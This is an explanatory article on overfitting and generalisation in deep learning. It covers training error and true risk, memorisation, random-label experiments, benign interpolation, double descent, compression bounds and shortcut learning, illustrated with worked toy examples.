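# Overfitting and generalisation in deep learning beyond memorisation

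## What overfitting has meant and what a test set can show

In statistics and machine learning, a model overfits when it matches the data used to build it better than it matches new data of the same kind. The opposite is generalisation, the ability to give correct outputs for inputs that weren't used to build the model. Both terms are older than deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers and often billions of adjustable numbers (weights). Practitioners guard against overfitting by setting aside part of their data, training the model on the rest, and counting its mistakes on the part they set aside. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. A model can pass this check and still fail in use, because the check only measures mistakes on the data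 that was set aside.

### Training error, true risk and the gap

Supervised learning starts from examples with known answers. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of predicting whether a papaya will taste good from its colour and softness. Colour and softness are features, the measured properties that describe an input, and "tasty" or "not tasty" is the label. In image recognition, the features may just be pixel values. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, contains 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with one of ten labels such as cat, ship or truck. A learning algorithm takes a list of labelled examples, called the training set, and returns a decision rule that maps every possible input to an output. In a neural network, the weights determine the decision rule, and training is the search for good weights.

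Most projects split their data into three sets. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh describe the usual practice, which is to fit the weights on the training set, compare variants of the model (with different settings, say) on the validation set, and use the test set to estimate how well the chosen variant will do on future data. The test set should not be used to make any choice about the model.

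An i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test adds the assumption that every training and test example is drawn independently from the same unknown probability distribution *D* over inputs and labels. Researchers usually make the two sets alike by shuffling a dataset and splitting it at random.

With that assumption in place, three quantities have exact definitions. In the notation of Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, the empirical error of a decision rule *h* on a sample *S* is the fraction of the sample that *h* gets wrong:

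$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in S : h(x) \neq y\}|}{|S|}$$

The true risk is the probability that *h* errs on a fresh draw from *D*:

$$L_D(h) = P_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\,h(X) \neq Y\,]$$

The generalisation gap is the difference between them when *S* is the training set:

$$\text{gap}(h) = L_D(h) - L_S(h)$$

Researchers can compute the empirical error from the training data. They can only estimate the true risk, because *D* is unknown. They use the error on the test set as the estimate, so the gaps they publish are test error minus training error.

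Suppose a program stores 1,000 examples, half labelled "yes" and half "no". For an input in its table it returns the stored label, and for any other input it tosses a coin. Its training error is 0%, but its test error on inputs outside the table is about 50%, so the gap is about 50 percentage points. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a similar spam filter that only memorises the e-mails a user has marked as spam, so it has no basis for judging a message with new wording.

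A program that tosses a coin for every input, stored or not, has the same true risk of 50% but no gap, because its training error is also 50%. The gap measures how far training error understates true risk, not how good the model is.

### Several faults under one name

Everyone would agree that the lookup table overfits, but they could mean different things by the word. In the lecture slides *Generalization (or Overfitting)*, Formánek (2025) collected six meanings from statistics and machine learning, including failing to generalise, fitting noise, reaching zero training error and starting from a misspecified model. The meanings that matter most in arguments about neural networks are fitting noise, having a large generalisation gap, and memorising examples.

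Noise is the part of the data that comes from accidents, such as labelling mistakes or measurement errors. A model fits noise when its decision rule reproduces these accidents as if they were a pattern. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a classic simulation by the statistician David Freedman. He started with variables unrelated to the outcome, kept those that looked statistically significant, and ran a regression on them using the same data. The regression indicated significant relationships where there were none.

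The size of the generalisation gap does not show its cause. If all 1,000 labels in the lookup table are correct, the program has fitted no noise, but the gap is still 50 points.

Memorisation concerns single examples. A model memorises a training example when it gets that example right only because the example was in the training set. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines an example's memorisation value as the probability that a model trained with the example gives it its recorded label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. For each entry in the lookup table, the probability falls from 100% to 50%, so the memorisation value is 0.5. The paper also shows that the average memorisation value, taken over examples and over random draws of the training set, equals the expected generalisation gap, and for the lookup table both are 0.5.

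That equality helps explain why several earlier papers defined memorisation as the gap. The survey *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) regards the definition as dated, partly because an average cannot identify which examples a model has memorised. An average can also hide memorisation. A network that memorises 50 wrongly labelled examples among 50,000 has fitted noise, but those 50 can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the expected gap.

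By Feldman's equality, a large expected gap on an i.i.d. test set implies a good deal of memorisation, which rules out a large gap without it. Another survey, *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023), nevertheless lists "overfitting, no memorization" as one of four possible combinations. Its illustration adds noise to the test records until some of them cross the model's decision boundary, so the test data no longer match the training distribution. The survey is therefore using "overfitting" to describe a change of distribution, and this use of the word is common elsewhere.

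### The classical advice to limit capacity

Some authors use "overfitting" in another sense, in which a model overfits if a simpler model would have generalised better in the same setting. *What is overfitting?*, an undated abstract from the German computing centre HLRS, separates this concept, based on simplicity, from the one based on the gap. The simplicity concept comes from the classical advice on how to choose a model.

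The advice concerns the model class and its capacity. The model class is the set of all decision rules that a learning algorithm could return, and its capacity is how flexibly it can fit whatever labels the data carry. For problems with two labels, the standard measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible labelling. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points that don't lie on one line in all eight ways, but they can't separate any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Lookup tables can produce any labelling of any number of inputs, so their VC dimension is infinite.

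Capacity matters because the training algorithm searches the class for a rule with low training error, and in a rich class some rule will fit the sample by luck. The central theorem of classical learning theory, as Sterkenburg and colleagues set it out, is that if the capacity is finite and the training set is large enough, then with high probability training error is close to true risk for every rule in the class at once, whatever the distribution. For a given amount of data, this guarantee is tighter when the capacity is smaller, and there is no such guarantee when the capacity is infinite.

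A class can also be too small to contain any good rule, in which case the model underfits. The University of Edinburgh notes illustrate both faults by fitting polynomials to the same handful of points: a quadratic underfits, and a ninth-order polynomial shows clear signs of overfitting. As capacity grows, training error keeps falling. Test error falls at first because the class gains better rules, then rises as training increasingly fits accidents of the sample. The plot of test error against capacity is U-shaped, and the classical aim was to find the capacity at the bottom of the U. *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a blog post that describes traditional overfitting as training a complex predictor on too few examples, lists as remedies a simpler predictor, more training examples, averaging over many predictors, and testing on untouched examples. Practitioners also use regularisation, which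 adds a penalty for complexity to the quantity that training minimises.

Capacity is not the same as the number of parameters. For example, the family of sine curves sin(*αx*) has one parameter but an infinite VC dimension. The theorem also establishes only when a guarantee exists, and does not predict failure where there is none. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a class of very high capacity may still do well on particular distributions, and large neural networks often do, even when they fit every training example perfectly.

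### What 10,000 fresh examples establish

A held-out test set gives a guarantee that does not depend on capacity at all. The derivation is short, and Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, a doctoral thesis, goes through it as follows. Fix the trained decision rule *h*. Then draw a test set *T* of *n* examples from *D*, and for each example record 1 if *h* errs and 0 if it does not. Since *h* was already settled, and the examples are independent draws from *D*, these ones and zeros are independent too, and each has an expected value equal to the true risk. Their average is the test error. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result on averages of bounded independent quantities, limits how far such an average is likely to stray from its expected value:

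$$P\big(\,|L_T(h) - L_D(h)| > \varepsilon\,\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and *n* to 10,000 gives an ε of √(ln(40)/20,000), or about 0.0136. Accuracy on 10,000 fresh examples is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of true accuracy, with 95% confidence. A network that scores 94% on such a test very probably has a true accuracy between 92.6% and 95.4%. The calculation does not depend on the number of weights or the training method. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so it is about 4.3 points for a test set of 1,000 examples, and halving it takes four times as many examples.

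*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions for this result: the test data must be independent of the model, they must be i.i.d. samples from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

When a model is used on data from another distribution, *D′*, the user needs to know *L_D′*(*h*). The average error on a test set from *D* still has expected value *L_D*(*h*), and Hoeffding's inequality still gives a correct interval for that value. Without further assumptions, however, the error on *D′* could be anything from 0% to 100%, and a larger test set from *D* would only narrow the interval around *L_D*(*h*). The i.i.d. test error therefore does not determine the result of an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data.

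The derivation assumes that *h* was fixed before *T* was drawn. If a team tries many models on *T* and keeps the best, *h* depends on *T*, and the expected value of the recorded ones and zeros is no longer the true risk. The test set has become a kind of training set, with the candidates as its model class. The harm is mild if the candidates were chosen in advance. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives a margin on the order of √(log *k*/*n*) for *k* models. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin that holds for 1,000 candidates at once on 10,000 examples is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single model.

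The bias can be larger when the choice of model depends on earlier scores, and the same paper puts it as high as √(*k*/*n*). Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 rules that assign "yes" or "no" to inputs at random, scores each on the 10,000 test examples, reverses every rule that scores below half, and combines them all by majority vote. A short calculation puts the vote's accuracy at about 60% on that test set, but it remains 50% on fresh data. Dwork and colleagues name tuning model settings and public competitions as ordinary ways in which researchers reuse test data like this. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over.

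### A model with no gap

A model trained on photographs of papayas from a single market stall could learn a rule that depends only on crate colour if the seller puts every tasty fruit in a blue crate and every other fruit in a green one. The rule makes no mistakes in training and none on 10,000 fresh photographs from the same stall. Its gap is zero, nobody has misused the test set, and the Hoeffding guarantee holds, so the true risk at this stall is very probably below 1.4%. But at a stall where all the crates are blue, the same rule labels every fruit tasty.

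None of the three senses of overfitting fits this model. Crate colour is not noise, because it keeps predicting taste at the first stall as long as the seller keeps the habit. There is no generalisation gap. The model has memorised nothing, because removing any one photograph from the training set would not change the rule.

Some writers stretch the word "overfitting" to cover such cases. The section *7.4 Overfitting* of an online textbook on artificial intelligence applies it to predictions based on regularities that do not appear in the test examples "or in the world from which the data ...", and Hardt reports the complaint that researchers "overfit to benchmarks" by building models that exploit artefacts in the data. This usage gives the crate rule and the lookup table the same name, although an i.i.d. test exposes the lookup table at once and will never expose the crate rule. More photographs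 from the same stall would not correct the crate rule either. Freiesleben and Zezulka locate the difficulty in the inference from the score: a valid test score supports claims about error on one distribution, and a claim about the task itself needs further assumptions. That leaves open what to call a model that has no generalisation gap but does the wrong thing.

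## Networks that memorise their training data and still pass the test

Large neural networks puzzled researchers because they can fit any labels at all, as a lookup table can, and yet often do well on fresh examples. The crate rule, by contrast, memorises nothing and still fails at the next stall. Memorising and failing on fresh data are therefore separate faults, and a model can have either without the other.

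### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained the same networks on real labels and on random labels. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They used small versions of two image networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two plain multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. Each network had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, or at least 24 per training image. They also trained a larger network, Inception V3, on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

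For the random runs, Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label with a random class and kept those labels fixed throughout training. They kept the same architecture and the same settings for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each computed from a few examples. Random labels have no connection with the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them one by one. Most of the networks fitted them almost perfectly. Training took longer only by a small constant factor, although they had expected it to stall or slow down badly.

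They also switched off the usual regularisers: data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and, for ImageNet, dropout (setting random parts of a layer's output to zero during training). For the perceptrons, weight decay was the only regulariser to switch off.

| Network and data | Training labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
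|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | on | 100% | 89.05% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | off | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | off | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | on | 99.90% | 81.22% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | off | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | random | off | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | true | on | 100% | 53.35% |
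| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | true | off | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | random | off | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | on | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | off | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | off | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Between the two extremes, they corrupted each CIFAR-10 label with probability *p*, varying *p* from 0 to 1. Each corrupted label was drawn uniformly from the ten classes, so at *p* = 0.5 about 45% of the training labels were wrong. The networks reached zero training error at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error of random guessing. At intermediate levels, the networks fit thousands of wrong labels exactly and still classified new images better than chance.

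Zhang and colleagues write that all the models still generalise very well without regularisers. That is fair for Inception on CIFAR-10, but the gap between training and test accuracy is almost 48 percentage points for the three-layer perceptron and almost 40 for Inception V3 on ImageNet. They need only the weaker claim that these networks do far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

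### What the random labels rule out

The two kinds of training run differ only in their labels, so nothing they share, such as the number of weights, the architecture or the training algorithm, can by itself explain why one network does well on new images and the other does not.

This undermines the classical capacity argument. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is almost a description of the experiment. For labels of +1 and −1, it is the average agreement between random labels σ and the best-fitting rule in the model class *H*:

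$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

The corresponding theorem bounds the true risk by the training error plus this complexity, plus a small term for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. If the class can fit every random labelling, the complexity is 1, and the theorem shows only that the error rate is at most 100%. Guarantees based on the VC dimension become uninformative for the same reason.

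A defender of the classical account could reply that SGD only ever reaches a small and simple part of the model class. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the results with random labels rule this out. If the reachable rules were that simple, none of them would fit random labels and the network's training error would have been high, but SGD did find rules that fit.

Uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model can change when one training example is replaced, also can't explain why the two runs generalise differently. It is a property of the training algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels, so it has the same value in both runs.

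Explicit regularisation cannot be the main explanation either. Without it, Inception lost only 3.3 points of test accuracy on CIFAR-10. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

The experiment does not contradict the classical theorems or rule out guarantees that depend on the data or on the particular model that training produces. The later dispute is about these guarantees.

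### How a model can fit noise and still predict well

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including the wrongly labelled ones. When an interpolating model still has a low test error, researchers call this benign overfitting or benign interpolation. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer the second name because "overfitting" implies bad generalisation.

Even linear regression can fit its training data exactly and still predict well on new data. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training it means solving *Xw* = *y*, where each row of *X* is one training input, *w* contains the weights and *y* contains the labels. With *n* examples and more than *n* features, these equations normally have infinitely many solutions. All of them fit the training labels exactly, but they give different predictions for new inputs.

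Zhang and colleagues show which solution SGD picks. If the weights start at zero, every step adds a multiple of some training input, so the final weights must have the form *w* = *X*ᵀα. Substituting this into *Xw* = *y* gives

$$XX^{\top}\alpha = y$$

which has exactly one solution when the training inputs are linearly independent. It is the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Nobody asked for small weights. The preference is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning procedure favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

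The papayas from the market stall show why small weights can make noise harmless. Suppose every papaya has a shared feature *s*, equal to +1 if the fruit is soft and −1 if it is hard, and that soft fruits are tasty and hard ones are not. Each papaya also has a serial number, coded as a feature of its own that equals 1 for that fruit and 0 for every other. Of 100 training papayas, ten have the wrong label. The model predicts *ws* + *v*ᵢ for papaya *i*, so it fits all 100 labels if each *v*ᵢ makes up the difference between the label and *ws*. The minimum-norm solution is the one with the smallest value of

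$$w^2 + \sum_i v_i^2 = w^2 + 90(1-w)^2 + 10(1+w)^2$$

This gives *w* = 80/101, or about 0.79. The weights on the serial numbers make up the difference, with a correction of 0.21 for each correctly labelled fruit and 1.79 for each wrongly labelled one. A new papaya has a serial number that never occurred in training, so that number's weight is 0 and the prediction is 0.79*s*, which always has the right sign. The model has fitted ten wrong labels exactly and still classifies every new papaya correctly.

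Another exact solution sets *w* to 0 and stores all 100 labels in the serial numbers. This is the lookup table again, and it predicts 0 for every new fruit. Its squared norm is 100, compared with 36.6 for the minimum-norm solution, where one shared weight supplies most of the value of 90 labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a similar "simple-plus-spiky" split in the mathematics of high-dimensional regression, where a smooth component makes the predictions and a spiky one fits the noise.

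The method works on real data too. Zhang and colleagues got a test error of 1.2% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by solving the equation for α. Adding regularisation did not reduce this error.

### Double descent

According to classical theory, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model capacity grows. Researchers who kept increasing capacity often saw the error fall a second time, a pattern known as double descent. The second fall begins near the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough capacity to fit all the training data.

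In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) fit *n* noisy samples of a smooth curve with a weighted sum of the first *p* Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. While *p* is below *n*, the best fit is unique and test error follows the classical U-shaped curve as *p* increases.

At *p* = *n*, only one such sum passes through all the noisy points, and it can swing wildly between them, so test error peaks. Beyond this threshold there are infinitely many exact fits, and gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest norm. In the usual scaling, a high-degree polynomial needs a larger weight to have the same effect as a low-degree one. The minimum-norm fit therefore fits as much of the data as possible with low-degree polynomials and uses high-degree ones sparingly to absorb the remaining noise, so test error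 falls again.

Interpolation is not always benign. Lavie and colleagues distinguish benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, in which the fit is roughly right but noise clearly harms it, and catastrophic overfitting, in which the model fits the training data and is wrong almost everywhere else. The peak in test error at the interpolation threshold is an example of catastrophic overfitting. Making a model near that peak either smaller or larger can improve it.

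A 2019 paper by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported double descent in neural networks, decision trees and ensembles, which combine many models. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a reply by Alicia Curth and others, who argue that for several of these methods the second descent disappears and the error curve is U-shaped when capacity is measured by the effective number of parameters. The reply does not cover deep networks. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) traces the pattern, which is older than its name, to work in physics and neural networks from 1989.

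### When memorising an example helps

Benign interpolation makes memorisation look harmless at best. Feldman's 2019 paper argued that it can be necessary. For a learning algorithm *A* and training set *S*, his leave-one-out memorisation value for example *i* is

$$\text{mem}(i) = P_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - P_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where *S*∖*i* is the training set without that example. In the papaya model, a correctly labelled fruit has a memorisation value of 0, because softness gives the right answer without it. A wrongly labelled fruit has a value of 1, because the model reproduces its label only if it was in the training set. The average over all 100 is 0.1. If fresh labels are wrong at the same 10% rate, the generalisation gap is also 0.1, as Feldman's equality requires.

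Those ten labels were errors, and storing them had no benefit. Feldman's argument is about examples that are correct but rare. Many natural datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. When a kind appears only once in the training set, the algorithm cannot distinguish an unusual example from a mislabelled one. If it ignores such examples, it avoids storing some errors, but it also gets the rare kinds wrong when they come up again.

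Avoiding memorisation can lower test accuracy considerably because there are so many rare kinds of case. Suppose that 5,000 kinds each make up one case in 50,000, or 10% of all cases together. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 37% of these kinds, or 1,840, will appear exactly once. Those 1,840 kinds make up about 3.7% of all new cases. If a single stored example is the only way to recognise its kind, an algorithm that does not memorise loses up to 3.7 percentage points of test accuracy.

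Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what happens when training discourages memorisation. They gave each training image a random label as well as its real one, and added an output layer to predict the random label. This layer can succeed only if the network's internal features identify individual images. On ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels by the end of training, although the network itself had trained only on the real classes.

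They then added a penalty that made the random labels harder to predict. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset with 100 classes, the same penalty left training accuracy unchanged and lowered test accuracy. When they trained on subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only if the subset was large, even though the networks memorised more on the small ones. On a version of ImageNet with a long tail, the penalised network could no longer recognise the classes with few examples. But when they added wrong labels to the ordinary training set, the penalty helped substantially.

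This pattern supports Feldman's argument, but only indirectly. The extra layer measures how recognisable each image is to the network, which differs from retraining without that image. The penalty also moved some memorisation into earlier layers instead of removing it. Becker and colleagues present their account of undersampled data as a hypothesis.

### Generalisation and memorisation at different times

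The amount of training matters as well as the size of the model. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described "grokking", in which small networks first fitted their training examples, did poorly on held-out ones for a long time, and then abruptly began to get those right too. Their datasets were small and algorithmic, such as tables of arithmetic operations with some entries held out. Grokking may happen because weight decay slightly favours the general solution, which has smaller weights but is harder to find. The held-out entries come from the same table as the training entries, so grokking is delayed success on an i.i.d. test. It shows that a large gap between training and test accuracy can close with further training.

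Image generators can also fit the training objective and memorise the training examples at different times. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train it, developers add noise to training images and fit a network, the denoiser, to predict the added noise. A denoiser that minimised this objective perfectly would make the generator reproduce its training images. Memorisation here means reproducing training examples, which differs from Feldman's definition for labels.

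In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) work out mathematically what happens as a diffusion model continues training. They distinguish between the training objective falling to zero, the generator reproducing its training examples, and the model failing to match the true distribution. Their analysis covers very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, with about as many training examples as each example has dimensions (pixel values, for instance).

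The denoiser first learns which dimensions vary together, and its error on fresh data is lowest after a training time roughly proportional to the number of dimensions. With much longer training, it develops narrow bumps around the training examples. The bumps drive the training objective to zero, but away from them the denoiser loses what it had learned and treats the data as pure noise. The generator almost never passes close enough to a bump to reproduce a training example. It collapses onto the training set only after far longer training, for a time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of dimensions.

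In the middle period, the model has overfitted its objective and lost accuracy on new data without copying anything. The papaya model did the opposite, storing ten wrong labels without making its predictions worse. The diffusion result is narrow because the generator in this setting can only produce samples from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which are very different from photographs. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues say that going further would require networks that learn new features, architectures with suitable structure, or simpler data.

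### Whether generalisation needs rethinking

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these enormous models are simple. Wilson replied that such a measure had existed for decades, and that understanding deep learning had never required rethinking generalisation.

Wilson's central idea is the soft inductive bias. The classical advice is to restrict the model class, for example to polynomials of low degree. Wilson would allow high-degree polynomials but penalise each weight more heavily as the degree rises. Such a model fits linear data with a straight line and uses high-degree terms only when lower-degree ones can't fit the data. In his demonstrations, a polynomial of degree 150 fits simple curves sensibly and can still fit pure noise. He also repeats the experiment with partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a standard statistical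 model from outside deep learning. It fits all the corrupted labels, and its test accuracy declines steadily as the corruption increases. These examples make a good case that benign interpolation is not unique to deep networks.

For a formal account, Wilson turns to a bound that does not depend on the size of the model class. Before seeing the data, assign every possible rule *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

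$$L_D(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If shorter descriptions get larger weights, a rule that takes *K* bits to write down can have a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. A network with millions of parameters then gets a useful guarantee if it has a low training error and compresses well. With 50,000 examples, this simple version of the bound is uninformative unless the network compresses to about 18 kilobytes or less. More refined versions give tighter bounds, and Wilson cites one that puts the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters below 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

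The bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. There are 10ⁿ ways to assign ten classes to *n* images, and weights totalling 1 must be spread across all of them. A rule that fits a typical random labelling therefore has a weight of around 10⁻ⁿ or less. The square root is then at least √(ln(10)/2), or about 1.07, so the bound guarantees nothing, as it should for random labels.

In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues objected to newer accounts that explain generalisation by the simplicity of a single model, such as its small norm or short description. Classical theorems link generalisation to the simplicity of a whole model class, without assuming that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that gives the same support to explanations based on a single model. They argue that compression bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to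 be compressible under the chosen weights. That is an assumption about the learning problem, and they think calling it Occam's razor hides how much it assumes.

They argue in part that the simplicity of a single model depends on how someone describes it. In the papaya example, coding each serial number as 100 instead of 1 leaves the model class unchanged but reduces the minimum-norm weight on softness from 0.79 to about 0.008, so a slight disturbance could reverse a prediction. In results from Zhang and colleagues, a smaller norm did not mean lower test error. When they preprocessed MNIST with a wavelet transform, the norm of the minimum-norm solution rose from about 220 to 390, while test error halved.

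No preference can be right for every problem. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, state the standard "no free lunch" result for two labels. For any learning rule and *m* training examples, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no errors at all, but the learned rule has an expected error of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{2|\mathcal{X}|}$$

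where |𝒳| is the number of possible inputs. When that number is huge, this is barely better than tossing a coin. A preference for simple models works only where the data suit it.

Wilson and Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree less about mathematics than about what counts as an explanation. Wilson's bound is a theorem that anyone can apply to a trained network by measuring its training error and compressed size, and its guarantee for that network doesn't assume that the world is simple. The bound does not explain why networks that fit photographs of cats and ships are compressible. Wilson points to evidence that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards short descriptions, which is a plausible explanation but not one that any bound proves. Older theory can certify these models, as Wilson argues, but Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that this leaves something to explain.

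### The assumption everyone shares

All of this evidence concerns fresh examples from the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10's test images. Wilson's bound limits *L_D*(*h*), the error on the distribution that supplied the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption substantial, but add that it is not at stake in the puzzle they discuss.

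The papaya calculation shows how much this leaves open, because it doesn't depend on *s* being softness. If *s* records crate colour instead, its weight is still 0.79 and the model still judges every new papaya from the first stall correctly, but it fails at the stall with only blue crates, as the crate rule did.

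## Redefining generalisation by intended and unintended solutions

The crate rule has no generalisation gap and involves no memorisation, so describing its fault requires comparing it with the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues proposed terms for that comparison. The intended solution is a decision rule that does the task as its designers meant it, including on data unlike the training set. A shortcut, such as the crate rule, is an unintended decision rule that does well on i.i.d. tests but fails on relevant OOD tests.

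### Four classes of decision rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested classes. The largest contains every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, most of which don't fit the training data. The second contains only the rules that fit that data. The third contains those that also pass an i.i.d. test, and the innermost contains the intended solution, which passes OOD tests as well.

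The lookup table fits only the training data. The crate rule also passes an i.i.d. test, so that test cannot distinguish it from the intended solution.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the classes with a toy dataset in which each image shows a white star or moon. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, moons always appear at the top left or bottom right, and the stars are larger than the moons. A network could therefore solve the task by shape, by area (counting white pixels) or by location. With the origin at the centre of the image, the location rule classifies an object at position (*u*, *v*) as a star when *uv* is positive and a moon when it is negative.

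The table gives the accuracy that five rules would have, assuming equal numbers of stars and moons. In the random-location test, stars are still larger than moons. In the random-size test, both shapes still appear in their usual corners.

| Decision rule | Training images | i.i.d. test | Random location | Random size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
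| Lookup table, with a coin toss for new images | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Location | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Area | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a network with three fully connected layers on these images. It did well on the i.i.d. test but fell to random guessing once location no longer indicated the category, so it had learned the location rule. Nothing in the training images indicated that people sort such objects by shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

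No single OOD test exposes every shortcut. A network that has learned the location rule still passes the random-size test, and one that has learned the area rule still passes the random-location test.

### Generalising in an unintended direction

Geirhos and colleagues argue that the star-and-moon network did generalise, because its location rule applies to every possible image and gives consistent answers for objects that never appeared in training. They call its reliance on location, which nobody wanted, a failure "to generalise in the intended direction".

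Image classifiers trained on photographs behave similarly. Standard networks label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty. They also give this label to some images that look like noise to people, and to others that look like aeroplanes, cats or food. They label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant". Conversely, rotating an object or adding a little noise can change a network's label when people still see the same object.

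Geirhos and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze using subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell. The anecdote rests on a personal communication, but it shows the same pattern of real learning based on an unintended cue.

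On this account, a change to the images should reduce accuracy if it removes or reverses the features the rule uses, even when people hardly notice the change. Accuracy should hold up if those features stay in place, however strange the new images look. In the toy example, the location rule still works when every object is doubled in size, but moving a star to the next corner reverses its answer.

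The prediction is useful only if someone names the feature in advance. After a failure, researchers can always suppose that the network used some unintended feature, but a low OOD score doesn't identify which one. To show that a network relies on location, they have to vary location while holding shape and size fixed.

### Rules with equal scores

A formal definition of a shortcut needs a second distribution. Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, use the training distribution *D* and an OOD distribution *D′*, and define the intended solution *h*\* as the rule with the lowest total error on both:

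$$h^* = \arg\min_h\,[L_D(h) + L_{D'}(h)]$$

A shortcut *s* then has nearly the same error as *h*\* on the training distribution and a far higher error on the other:

$$L_D(s) \approx L_D(h^*), \qquad L_{D'}(s) \gg L_{D'}(h^*)$$

Here *L* can stand for any measure of average error. Wen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two curves, 1.5*x*⁵ + 2*x* and 1.5*x*⁴ + 2*x*. The curves differ by at most about 0.12 between 0 and 1, but at *x* = 2 their values are 52 and 28.

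They generated 1,000 training labels from the fifth-power curve, with *x* between 0 and 1 and random noise of about 0.1, and trained three small networks on them. Each network received *x* and one extra input, which was *x*⁵, *x*⁴ or a constant zero. All three fitted the training data. On values of *x* between 1 and 2, the network with *x*⁵ had a typical error of 0.24 against the fifth-power curve. The one with *x*⁴ had an error of 9.06 against that curve but only 0.26 against the fourth-power curve. The network with the constant matched neither curve. Since *x*⁴ is computed from *x*, the extra input gave the network no new information and only changed which rule it learned.

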